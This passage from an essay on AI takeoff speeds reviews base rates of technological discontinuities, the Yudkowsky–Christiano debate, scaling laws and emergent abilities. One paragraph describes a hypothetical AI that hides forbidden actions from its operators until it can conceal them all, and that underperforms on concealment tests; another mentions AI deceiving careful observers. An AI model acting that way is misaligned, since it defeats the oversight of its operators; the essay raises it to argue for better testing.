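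Brundage thought AlphaGo might have been a few years ahead of the trend in reported performance, but he wasn't sure it was ahead at all after adjusting for hardware, data and effort. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in Go programs and predicted superhuman play in four years. His prediction was off by one year.

Adjusting for spending explains why AlphaGo got so strong, but it doesn't change how strong an opponent Lee Sedol faced. If a developer can make an AI system much more capable by suddenly spending more on it, anyone who deals with that system faces a jump, even if the underlying methods improved smoothly.

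### Cases that people chose because they looked sudden

AI Impacts paid people for examples of abrupt progress, and says its cases are probably heavily skewed toward large jumps. It therefore treats the 32 percent figure as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends contain one. Other errors could make jumps look rarer than they are. The researchers studied some trends for only part of their history, and requiring a clear earlier trend can exclude real jumps that left poor records. Grace also came to think jumps were more common than she had first believed, partly because the team kept finding them where it wasn't looking for them.

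Sempere tried to get around the problem by starting from a list that nobody had compiled with jumps in mind. He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's articles on the history of technology. After reading briefly about each, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have one and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which gives a base rate of 24 percent for big discontinuities.

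He guessed that a closer look would confirm only about a third of the 12 as large and robust, leaving 4 out of 50, or roughly 10 percent. Eight technologies on his list also appear in the AI Impacts study, and three of those showed large, robust jumps when researchers collected the data. His guess therefore looks reasonable, though eight is a tiny sample. He also worried that his interest in discontinuities made him too ready to see them.

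Technologies that made big jumps took an average of 88 years to do so, counting from the start of the technology, or from 1750 if it was older. He left out printing, whose jump came in 1450. That suggests a yearly chance of a big jump of about 1 percent for a technology that jumps at some point, and 0.1 percent for one we know nothing else about.

Sempere raised his estimate for AI to a 30 percent chance of a large, robust jump at some point. If AI is the kind of technology that jumps, he put the chance at perhaps 2 percent a year. He admitted that he hadn't made this adjustment in a principled way, and noted that such figures might apply only while humans do the research. Some data supports the 10 percent figure, but the increase to 30 is basically his intuition.

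### Where jumps happen, and whether AI is such a place

Grace's team found that jumps were concentrated in what it calls product features, which are qualities that are good to have but aren't the main purpose of a product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 product feature trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, including less robust jumps, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. Trends in the size of objects averaged more than five.

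One likely reason is that people often choose how big to make something. The Paris Gun, which the German army used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, fired shells about 25 miles up, when the previous known record was around one mile. It was inaccurate, wore out its barrels, and was meant to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

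The size of a training run is also a choice, so a company could build one far larger than any before it, as happened with the *Great Eastern*. That ship was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, which put it four centuries ahead of the trend. But training compute is growing about fivefold a year, so a run five times larger than any before it would be only one year ahead, and a run a hundred times larger would be less than three years ahead. Few companies could pay for a run that large. A lead of two or three years in AI would be alarming, but it would be too short for a list of ten-year jumps.

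The team also considered whether jumps are rarer in things that people are trying hard to improve. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* argues that people who care about a metric search hard for improvements and can usually find plenty of small ones. Atlantic crossings fit this idea. Between 1841 and 1909, while passenger liners competed for a speed title called the Blue Riband, the largest jump was ten years. Aircraft later produced several larger jumps, when crossing the Atlantic fast was less of a goal in itself. AI Impacts calls this weak support. Aircraft were also a new technology, which could also explain the larger jumps. Grace lists the question as open.

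If the idea is right, we should expect fairly smooth progress in the things AI companies compete on, such as coding and mathematics, because the companies have a lot of money and thousands of people looking for small improvements. We have less reason to expect smooth progress in abilities that nobody is aiming for. Training a model to write better software may also make it better at breaking into computers, and if nobody has been measuring that ability, there will be no trend to use for predicting it.

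AI also has many abilities that could matter. If ten of them each had an independent 1 percent chance of a large jump in a given decade, the chance of at least one jump would be almost 10 percent. So even when the base rate for a single trend is low, the chance of a jump somewhere can be fairly substantial.

A field also doesn't always return to its earlier rate of progress after a jump. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. In 1956 a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, set an airspeed record 19 years ahead of trend. The record had been rising by 16 miles per hour a year, and after that flight it rose by 129 a year.

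## Theoretical reasons to expect or doubt a jump in AI

Using base rates means treating AI as one more technology, but people who expect a jump usually think AI is a special case, for reasons specific to intelligence or software. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, announced a collection of such reasons and asked readers for more. She didn't yet find any of them very compelling, but suspected she was missing something, because many people who had thought about the question disagreed with her.

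The collection, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. On the day Grace announced it, Christiano (2018) published a similar survey, *Takeoff speeds*, which favored gradual progress. In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about that essay in an online chat, after Yudkowsky had gone through it section by section. MIRI, the AI safety institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, published the transcript.

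Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, criticizes the older arguments for not distinguishing between two events that people often discuss as one. In a "sudden emergence", AI systems remain mostly inconsequential until one of them is suddenly extremely capable. In an "explosive aftermath", AGI rapidly becomes much more capable after it arrives. An argument that AGI would quickly redesign itself supports an explosive aftermath, but isn't evidence that AGI would arrive suddenly. Garfinkel considers a sudden emergence the less likely of the two. If AGI emerges gradually, people may have a good deal of time to deal with its risks, even if what follows is very fast.

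### Christiano's case for a slightly worse version first

Christiano's general argument is that it is usually easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. If many people are trying, and the worse version is nearly as valuable, somebody will build the worse version first. An AI slightly less capable than an incredibly intelligent one would still transform the economy and warfare. So the world will already have changed a great deal by the time the incredibly intelligent AI arrives.

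He makes the same argument about investment. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could almost certainly have raised half as much to train an AI that would only transform the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime. Investors would have to be very inattentive to miss that opportunity.

Yudkowsky agrees that a slightly worse version will come first, but doubts that its effect will be only slightly smaller. An hour before the first nuclear pile at the University of Chicago could sustain a chain reaction, there was a pile that almost could, and it was useless for generating power. He also asks where to find a company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10 percent of Amazon's market value, or a cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions.

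The business examples are weaker than the nuclear one. Customers and sellers prefer the marketplace that already has the most of both, so a company with slightly worse software can end up with almost none of the market. This shows how uneven rewards can be, but not whether the software improved in a jump. Still, Yudkowsky is right that Christiano's argument requires a predecessor that can do similar things, not just one that is similar in other ways. The main arguments for a jump are attempts to explain why there might be no such predecessor.

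### What human evolution suggests

Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives with similar brains, but only humans build nuclear plants. Yudkowsky treats this as evidence about intelligence in general. Natural selection adds genes only a few at a time. It favored human ancestors who were good at things like chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains could also do metallurgy and nuclear physics. So some fairly small change to a chimp-like brain must bring ability across an enormous range of subjects. AI developers could come across a similar change.

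Christiano replies that chimps are nearly useless because evolution didn't select for usefulness. It selects for reproductive success, which changes gradually, but other traits can change very quickly as a side effect. AI developers are trying to make useful systems, so they should find the useful changes early, while their systems are still weak in other respects. AI Impacts adds that it is quite unclear whether humans were disproportionately better than earlier hominids at surviving and prospering in the short term, which evolution did select for.

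Christiano also puts a limit on how much the human case should change anyone's mind. Let *s* be the probability, before looking at the evidence, that evolution would have produced a leap like ours even if intelligence normally improves smoothly. Someone who thinks intelligence is jumpy can give the leap a probability of at most 1, so

strength of the evidence = P(leap if jumpy) ÷ P(leap if smooth) ≤ 1 ÷ *s*

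If *s* is one half, the evidence can at most double the odds that intelligence is jumpy. A person who started at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, could reach at most 33 percent. If *s* is one tenth, the same person could reach 71 percent. Yudkowsky thinks theories that explain away awkward data often deserve a low prior probability, so this limit may constrain his estimate very little.

Another reply is that culture explains most of the rise in human capabilities. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* points out that other animals learn throughout their lives, but what they have learned is lost when they die, and only their genes carry information forward. Humans can teach their children and, more recently, write things down. A modest improvement in the ability to learn from others could therefore have a huge effect over thousands of years, without making any individual much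 cleverer. If this is what happened, today's AI may be unable to jump in the same way, because language models already train on a great deal of what people have written.

This reply leaves open why culture took off in humans in particular. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* discusses whether simple changes to chimps would have made them much better at accumulating culture. If so, evolution didn't produce a large and easy improvement because it wasn't selecting for that ability. Christiano would expect AI developers not to miss such an improvement, but they could if they didn't realize which ability mattered.

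Yudkowsky mainly objects that Christiano gives reasons why AI might differ from evolution, then returns to smooth progress as the default without deriving a curve for AI. He concedes that the curve should look at least somewhat different when people are aiming for generality, and that the first general AI may well have a simpler "brain" than a chimp's. But a project could then give such a system a hundred times more computing power, and Christiano's argument doesn't establish that the next step would take years.

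Later developments have favored Christiano on one point. Language models became useful in law, medicine, programming and many other fields while they were still clearly worse than experts, and they improved over several generations. A weak form of generality came first, which Yudkowsky had allowed for in 2021. He described OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as having a "weirdly shallow kind of generality" and said that such systems might be around for a few years before something deeper. Nobody has found a test that would rule out the deeper kind.

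### One missing idea

One argument for a jump is that AI may be only one idea short of complete. AI Impacts reasons that if intelligence is conceptually simple, people might discover it in a few steps, or even one, and because intelligence is so valuable, each step should bring a huge gain. One reason to suspect simplicity is that evolution found human intelligence relatively quickly. Another is that the mental moves needed to play Go might be most of what a large class of intellectual work requires.

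But people have invented plenty of simple and valuable things, and large jumps have still been rare. AI Impacts would want a strong reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple even compared with other inventions, plus evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. People may also have found the idea already. If deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, is basically the right method, what remains may be mostly more hardware and adjustments, which developers can add gradually.

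Christiano says AI applications have historically owed relatively little to key insights, and asks believers in a "secret sauce" for examples of the pattern they have in mind. Yudkowsky cites humans and chimps, fission weapons, AlphaGo, the Wright brothers, and the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. He also cites AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It did much better than researchers in that field expected, even though an earlier AlphaFold had already surprised them.

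Yudkowsky thinks DeepMind built AlphaFold 2 by combining many pieces that had precedents scattered around AI, rather than from one insight, and that no other group knew how to put together something so complicated. This is a good answer to the claim that progress must be smooth because useful systems consist of many parts. Outsiders can still see a jump if one team assembles all the parts before anyone else has assembled half of them.

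Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about how often a single trick turns failure into success. Yudkowsky imagined a system that doesn't work until somebody tells its builders about batch normalization, a technique that keeps the numbers passing between a network's layers in a manageable range. Christiano said this would happen "all the time" in individual AI projects, but not to the best systems in a field. The teams at the front have already found the easy improvements, so it is hard for them to get a giant gain from one more.

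AI Impacts considers a related argument that AGI might "start high". The first aeroplane didn't fly far or fast, but it was already 40 feet wide. The first AGI might likewise start with a large amount of some new and important quality. AI Impacts replies that an important quality should affect something people already measure, such as how much profit one can make from a given amount of resources. A high start on a new measure would then cause a jump on an old one, and such jumps are rare. That seems right for economic qualities, but it is less reassuring about the ability to deceive a careful observer, which could be dangerous well before it affected profits.

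AI has so far become useful in many fields without a final insight that suddenly produced general intelligence. This counts against the view that AI would not be useful until someone found such an insight, but there could still be one to find.

### Nearly all of a task, and then all of it

A system that handles nearly every step of a task may be worth much less than one that handles every step. The effect in the earlier ten-step example is stronger for longer tasks. With 50 steps and a reliability of *p* per step, the chance of finishing is *p*⁵⁰, which is 0.5 percent at 90 percent reliability and 61 percent at 99 percent.

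The calculation also shows that a sudden rise in ability would require a sudden fall in the error rate, which thresholds don't explain. Suppose developers halve the error rate each year, starting from 10 percent. The chance of finishing the task rises from 0.5 percent to 8, then 28, then 53 percent over three years. This would be very fast progress, and a customer who needs a system that succeeds at least half the time would see nothing useful until the third year. But somebody who measured errors per step could predict this.

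Real systems can also notice and repair their mistakes, which the formula leaves out, and people can help. A system that gets each step right 90 percent of the time makes an average of five mistakes in 50 steps, compared with half a mistake for one that is right 99 percent of the time. The worse system already saves most of the labor if a person can spot and fix the five mistakes quickly, but it saves nothing if finding them takes as long as doing the job. How much the value jumps between the two systems therefore depends a lot on how hard the work is to check.

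In a later conversation, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, discussed driverless cars. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 had few applications because it was "not quite right and not quite complete", like a car that drives well in 99 percent of road situations and is "economically almost worthless". Christiano thought GPT-3's usefulness was limited much more because it was dumb than because it failed to cover every case. Yudkowsky said the 99 percent car could be used in new cities built with fences to keep everything else off the road, but he thought real governments wouldn't allow this.

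Driverless taxis have since gone into service on ordinary streets in selected cities, with restrictions on where they can go. Companies could sell rides before their cars could drive everywhere, which is some evidence against Yudkowsky's version of the threshold. But the taxis did need to be extremely reliable within their areas, and getting there took years of testing with little revenue.

AI Impacts describes how replacing people all at once could cause a sudden improvement. A machine that takes over a job needs to be good enough at every part of it, so by the time it can do the hardest part, it may be far better than people at the others. A driverless car might be very good at noticing cyclists years before it is safe overall, so cyclists' safety could improve suddenly when such cars become common. AI Impacts doubts that this causes many large jumps, since new technologies replace old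 ones all the time and usually begin by assisting people.

Yudkowsky's most worrying threshold concerns incentives. Suppose an AI wants to do something its operators would forbid. It would do nothing if it could conceal only 95 percent of its actions, because it would expect to be caught, but it might act once it could conceal everything. Its behavior could therefore change abruptly even if its skill at concealment improved smoothly. People couldn't learn about the danger from small, failed attempts, because a sensible AI wouldn't make them. This is a reason to test for skill at concealment directly, using a test that works even if the AI is trying to look less skilled than it is.

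### Hardware waiting for a method

A jump could also come from a hardware overhang, in which the world has vast computing power but lacks a method for using it to produce general intelligence. Whoever finds the method can immediately run it on all the available hardware. The more hardware has accumulated by then, the bigger the jump.

AI Impacts gives a version of the argument based on how much computation each stage of development takes. Searching through possible designs for an AGI probably takes more computation than training one, and training one takes more than running it. So a project with enough hardware to find the right design has enough to run many copies. If a company trains a model on 100,000 chips and each copy needs 10 chips, it can run 10,000 copies the day training ends.

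But the ability to make copies is not new. A company that writes a better audio player can put it on millions of machines immediately, and the effect is small because those machines already had one that was only slightly worse. Likewise, if 10,000 copies of last year's AI model were already at work, the effect of replacing them would depend on how much better the new model is. AI Impacts concludes that copying can amplify a jump with another cause but can hardly start one.

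A similar reply applies to the size of a single system. If more hardware brings unusually large gains, developers should be using extremely large amounts of it well before AGI. A sudden opportunity for such gains would therefore have to come from a sudden change in something else.

Yudkowsky does describe such a change, in which a company gets an exciting result and its board decides to "go all in" and spend $100 million on a larger version. The unused resource in this story is money rather than chips. The story was more plausible in 2021 than it is now, because AI developers have since raised their spending to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and the largest training runs are already about as large as companies can readily pay for and supply with power. An exciting result could still persuade a company to move chips from other work, but there is much less room for a hundredfold increase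 overnight.

An overhang could come back if something stopped developers from using what they had. Christiano said a hard takeoff was very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its capabilities, and then one day became willing. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* claims that continuous progress is more likely if AGI comes soon than if it comes late. The overhang argument would support this if chips keep getting cheaper while a necessary method remains undiscovered. But it is a poor general argument for developing AGI quickly, because a delay also gives people more time to prepare.

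### Is AI an industry or an invention?

Much of the disagreement is about what AI resembles. Christiano compared it to early computers, semiconductors, cars, trains and solar panels, and said that Yudkowsky was comparing it to nuclear weapons. He guessed that Yudkowsky would instead think nearly all of technological history supports a hard takeoff and only a strange selection of it supports a slow one. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent debates about AI's future are largely subjective, philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change rather than about the AI systems themselves.

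Yudkowsky suggested that he saw AGI as an innovation, while Christiano saw it as a measure of performance across a whole industry. Christiano agreed, and said that innovations usually start small and come to look like industries as they grow. His example was the Wright Flyer, which had to become much better before it was important, and by then many companies were improving aeroplanes. He granted that the atomic bomb was closer to the innovation end than almost anything else. But even the bomb took years of expensive work, and he thought Yudkowsky expected something much more extreme from AI.

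Yudkowsky thinks Christiano's picture leaves out secrets, the investor Peter Thiel's term for things that people could know but few do. Progress would be smooth only if many well-funded groups already knew which path leads to AGI and were investing in it, so that nobody could spend $1 billion on it before anyone else had spent $100 million. He thinks this is unlike the usual history of technology, in which important advances "very very often" happen where few people are investing. When DeepMind built AlphaGo, plenty of companies were investing in better software, but no other team of that size was building a similar system.

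Christiano agreed that progress can jump in neglected fields. He made a rough estimate for Go using Elo ratings. Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year, and DeepMind's best self-taught program was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in 5 years, or 11 years ahead of the trend. Faster hardware accounted for at least 2 of those years, and games between versions of the same program exaggerate differences in strength. His final best guess was that DeepMind was about 10 years ahead.

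That is a large concession, because a gain of that size is about at AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial discontinuity, although DeepMind made it over several versions of its program rather than in one. Christiano, much like Brundage, attributes the gain to a large laboratory entering a field that hardly anyone had invested in. He expected such jumps to become rarer as investment in a field grew, and he expected AGI to come from a field with far more investment than language modeling had in 2021.

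### What would count against each of them

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky had a chance to test this on a new result. A system called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari games from only 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. Yudkowsky thought the result, if true, might falsify Christiano's view, since DeepMind had worked on the same kind of system. The writer Gwern estimated that DeepMind's comparable program, a version of MuZero, would have needed about four times as much experience to do as well.

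Christiano wasn't very surprised. He guessed that the field had improved about fourfold and then twofold in the two preceding years, so another fourfold gain was not far out of line. He also doubted that DeepMind had tried hard to learn from so little play. If DeepMind had made a similar effort and failed, he would have given a new project of the same size only a 10 to 20 percent chance of making big progress, and would have counted its success as evidence against his view. Yudkowsky replied that AGI, too, might come out of an area that few people had worked on for two years. This is a fair point, because it is easy to claim after the fact that nobody was really trying.

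Christiano therefore named some developments before AGI that would "seriously challenge" his view, mainly a big AI application that came from clever insights in an uncrowded field. For instance, he would have been very surprised if the Atari result had turned out to be crucial for making robots work. He accepted that his view depended on AGI coming from mainstream AI research, and called this "a load-bearing assumption". He also said he would move toward Yudkowsky's view if research spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

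These are good commitments, and they have held up reasonably well so far. The most capable and profitable AI systems since 2021 have come from language modeling, which was already a busy field and quickly became much busier. But Christiano's assumption is about where AGI will come from, and it could fail for AGI even if it holds for every earlier advance.

It was harder to say what would count as evidence against Yudkowsky's view. He expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep AI from doing much for the economy until it was powerful enough to ignore them. A company might design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, but this wouldn't help much if approval still took years. So he predicted fairly ordinary economic growth, followed by catastrophe. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex, OpenAI's new programming model, stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap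 within two. Christiano thought someone who allowed for so many outcomes shouldn't claim afterwards that events had proved him right.

Later events bear on a few things Yudkowsky said. When Christiano described a world with trillions of dollars invested in AI and probably trillions in revenue, Yudkowsky said it sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He also said that 10 percent growth in world output in one year, clearly because of AI, would sound much more like Christiano's account coming true, though it was possible on his own model. As Christiano expected, investment has risen far above the roughly $10 billion a year he estimated for AI research in 2021. The 10 percent growth hasn't happened. World output also hasn't doubled in four years, or in one, so Christiano's own test of a gradual takeoff is still unresolved.

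They also discussed whether a jump would be visible in the curves that relate a model's loss to its size. Christiano asked if those curves would look distinctive as a system reached what Yudkowsky called "the real core of generality". Yudkowsky asked in return if the transformer had made the curves jump. Christiano said it hadn't really. It had helped significantly, but the gain wasn't huge compared with what developers got from continuing to make models larger. Yudkowsky answered that the decisive technology might not bring a big jump on existing tasks either, but might improve much faster with scale on tasks that weren't yet popular and so had no earlier curve for comparison.

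## What scaling laws predict and where the prediction fails

The curves that Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about have a fairly simple formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. The models trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that make up a model's text. Hoffmann's team proposed this formula for the final loss:

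*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols on the right are constants, which researchers adjust until the formula matches their results as closely as possible.

*E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because a writer could often have continued a sentence in several ways. *A*/*N*ᵅ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and *B*/*D*ᵝ is the extra loss from its limited training. Both shrink slowly. If α is one third, halving the loss from limited size takes eight times as many parameters.

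Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens of text takes roughly 6*ND* operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text. Hoffmann's team concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. An earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The team predicted that a model a quarter of that size, trained on over four times as much text, would make better use of about the same compute. They trained this model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tasks.

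### The constants, and a model ten times larger

Chinchilla's advice turned out to be better than the constants in its formula. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI reconstructed 240 of the original results from the positions and colors of dots in a published chart. When they fitted the formula again, they got rather different constants, because the original team's fitting program had stopped too early. The original constants implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, which is what Chinchilla itself used.

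| Fit | *E* | *A* | α | *B* | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.0 | 0.3478 | 2,085.4 | 0.3658 |

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, its predicted loss is

1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974

If a developer makes the model ten times larger and keeps the same text, the middle term shrinks by a factor of 10^0.3478, or about 2.2, and the loss falls to 1.929. If the developer also uses ten times as much text, total compute rises to a hundred times the original and the loss falls to 1.886.

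Using a larger model raises the typical probability given to the correct next token (the geometric mean) from 13.9 percent to 14.5 percent, and training it on more text as well raises that probability to 15.2 percent. It's hard to guess from such small changes whether the new model will be able to practice law.

The original constants predict almost the same gain from the larger model, but they put the loss after the hundredfold increase in compute at 1.806, below the corrected formula's minimum possible loss of 1.817. The corrected formula therefore rules out a model that the original one predicts, although both were fitted to largely the same experiments. The corrected minimum has a standard error of 0.03, which is larger than the gap between these two figures. That error is also large compared with the 0.069 of loss that the corrected formula predicts will remain above the minimum after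 the hundredfold increase.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested this kind of extrapolation on Hoffmann's data. The formula described the whole data set well, but when the researchers fitted it only to runs with less compute, its predictions for the rest got worse as the gap in compute grew. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in another of the original team's fitting methods.

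The advice to grow model size and data together still holds after these corrections. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with compute if α and β are nearly equal. With the corrected constants, a hundredfold increase in compute changes this ratio by about 11 percent.

### The GPT-4 forecast

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI used a similar formula to predict GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after training began, using models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and no partial results from GPT-4 itself. OpenAI calls the forecast highly accurate.

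OpenAI also tried to forecast coding skill, using HumanEval, a benchmark in which models write short Python functions. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It then predicted GPT-4's success rate from models with at most a thousandth of the compute, and recorded the predictions before GPT-4 finished training. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

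This was an impressive result, but the method only works on problems that small models can occasionally solve. OpenAI fitted a curve to the logarithm of the success rate, which is undefined when the rate is zero, so it restricted the forecast to problems that every model would solve at least once in a large number of attempts. The problems this excludes are the ones that matter most to someone worried about a sudden new capability.

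At least one trend also reversed. The Hindsight Neglect questions describe a bet and its outcome, and ask whether the person was right to take it. A good bet can lose, so the correct answer depends on the odds rather than the outcome. Larger models had been doing worse on these questions than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did much better. Anyone extending the earlier trend would have predicted that it would do worse.

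### How a smooth loss can hide a sudden skill

Loss is an average over a large amount of text, and a skill may affect very little of it. Suppose one token in 10,000 is a digit in the answer to a sum. A model that guesses among the ten digits has a loss of 2.3 on such a token, while one that gives the right digit a probability of 90 percent has a loss of 0.1. Learning arithmetic would therefore reduce the average loss by about 0.0002. That is roughly a two-hundredth of the reduction from making Chinchilla ten times larger, so the loss curve would look equally smooth whether the model learned the skill gradually or suddenly.

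If a model learns thousands of small skills, each abruptly but at different times, its average loss will still decline steadily.

### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. They called such abilities emergent, and nobody could have predicted them just by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a typical chart of an emergent ability, the score stays near the level of random guessing as compute grows, then rises well above it.

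Arithmetic is the best-known example. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that when adding three-digit numbers, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 percent right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent.

Some techniques also began to help only once models reached a certain size. Asking a model to write out intermediate steps before answering a mathematical problem didn't beat ordinary prompting until models had around 100 billion parameters. In one study, training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but helped at about 100 billion. Another team soon got the technique to work in smaller models of a different design.

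Flat performance as models grow can mislead experts, as it did with Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when it saw a single example. Its developers suggested that the design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Scaling Google's PaLM to 540 billion parameters later raised it above chance without that change.

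Wei's team added that the model size at which an ability appears can change, and that better data can lower it. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, GPT-3 needed its full 175 billion parameters to score clearly above chance. LLaMA, a later model, scored higher with 13 billion parameters and less compute.

### Does the scoring create the jump?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that researchers had mostly created these jumps by their choice of metric. The arithmetic is that of the earlier ten-step task, with tokens in place of steps. If a model's errors on a ten-token answer are independent, its scores are:

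| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens, on average | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |

Someone who counts wrong tokens instead of perfect answers sees improvement from the start.

A score of zero on a small test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. If a model gets each token right 50 percent of the time and a correct answer requires ten correct tokens, it has a 91 percent chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test. On a 10,000-question test, it would get about ten right.

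Schaeffer's team tested both effects on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The abrupt rises became smooth when they counted errors in individual digits. When they kept the strict metric but generated many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 benchmarks on which other researchers had labelled abilities as emergent. More than 92 percent of these labels involved just two metrics. One gives credit only if the answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model considers the correct option the most likely. The jumps disappeared when the paper rescored several of these abilities in Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answers. The paper also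 produced apparent emergence in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh metric.

The three-digit addition results also look less mysterious on this account. If the answer has four digits and errors are independent, scores of 1, 8 and 80 percent correspond to getting about 32, 53 and 95 percent of digits right. The last step is still a big improvement, but the model was also 13 times larger. The comparison includes no models between those two sizes, so the chart can't show how sudden the improvement was.

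I think this is a good explanation for many of the published cases.

 It leaves open whether all of them are artifacts, and whether anyone could have seen the rise coming.

### Abilities that stay abrupt

Wei's team had anticipated part of the objection. For six emergent tasks, they measured the models' loss on the correct answers and found that it improved even among small models whose scores were no better than chance. But this didn't let them predict the size at which scores would start to rise. To predict that, researchers would need to know in advance which smooth quantity to track and how it relates to success on the task, which is harder than finding such a quantity afterwards.

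Some abilities also look abrupt on smooth metrics. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models with up to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Performance on eight of the twelve benchmarks improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark, and mathematical word problems in two languages), models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2.

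For the two exam benchmarks, Du's team also measured the probability that the model gave to the correct option. This smooth metric stayed flat until about the same point. The scores then climbed gradually, so the curve bent rather than jumped. Still, a forecaster who had seen only the flat part would have had no reason to expect the climb.

Chance can also affect whether a model learns a skill. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times on addition, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's initial parameters and the order of its data. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had largely failed. The split remained when the team used a continuous measure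 of error.

As the models got larger, the share of successful runs rose fairly gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it sees only one of the possible results. It might see a sudden jump at one model size, while another developer using the same method with a different random seed sees it at the next size.

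Zhao's team found a similar split in real language models, though they had to simulate separate training runs by resetting the last layers of an existing model. With one mixture of training data, the MMLU scores of 80 copies of a 500-million-parameter model fell into two groups. Some copies couldn't produce answers in the multiple-choice format. All copies of a model three times larger scored at about the level of guessing or better. Part of the abrupt improvement on MMLU may therefore come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions rather than learning history or law.

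Abrupt changes are sometimes predictable. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, watched for an early internal sign of a particular skill in 30 small language models. The sign predicted the order in which the models would acquire the skill almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.977), and it typically appeared about 15 percent of the training run before the skill did. Such a forecast requires knowing which skill to expect and which sign precedes it.

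A strict, all-or-nothing metric is sometimes the right one. A bank transfer doesn't arrive if one of the ten digits in the account number is wrong. If an attacker needs every step of a break-in to work, a sudden change in the number of successful break-ins is real even when progress on each step is smooth.

### How often task scores follow a law

Developers want to predict benchmark scores as well as loss. When a score is a simple function of loss, a forecaster can fit that function to small models and extend it to larger ones. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) checked how often this works, using 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 of them, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably.

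Only some of the other 61 percent were sudden breakthroughs. On some tasks, larger models did worse, or first better and then worse. Other results were very noisy or had no visible trend. So the figure measures how often a simple forecast would have failed in one set of experiments, not how often abilities jump.

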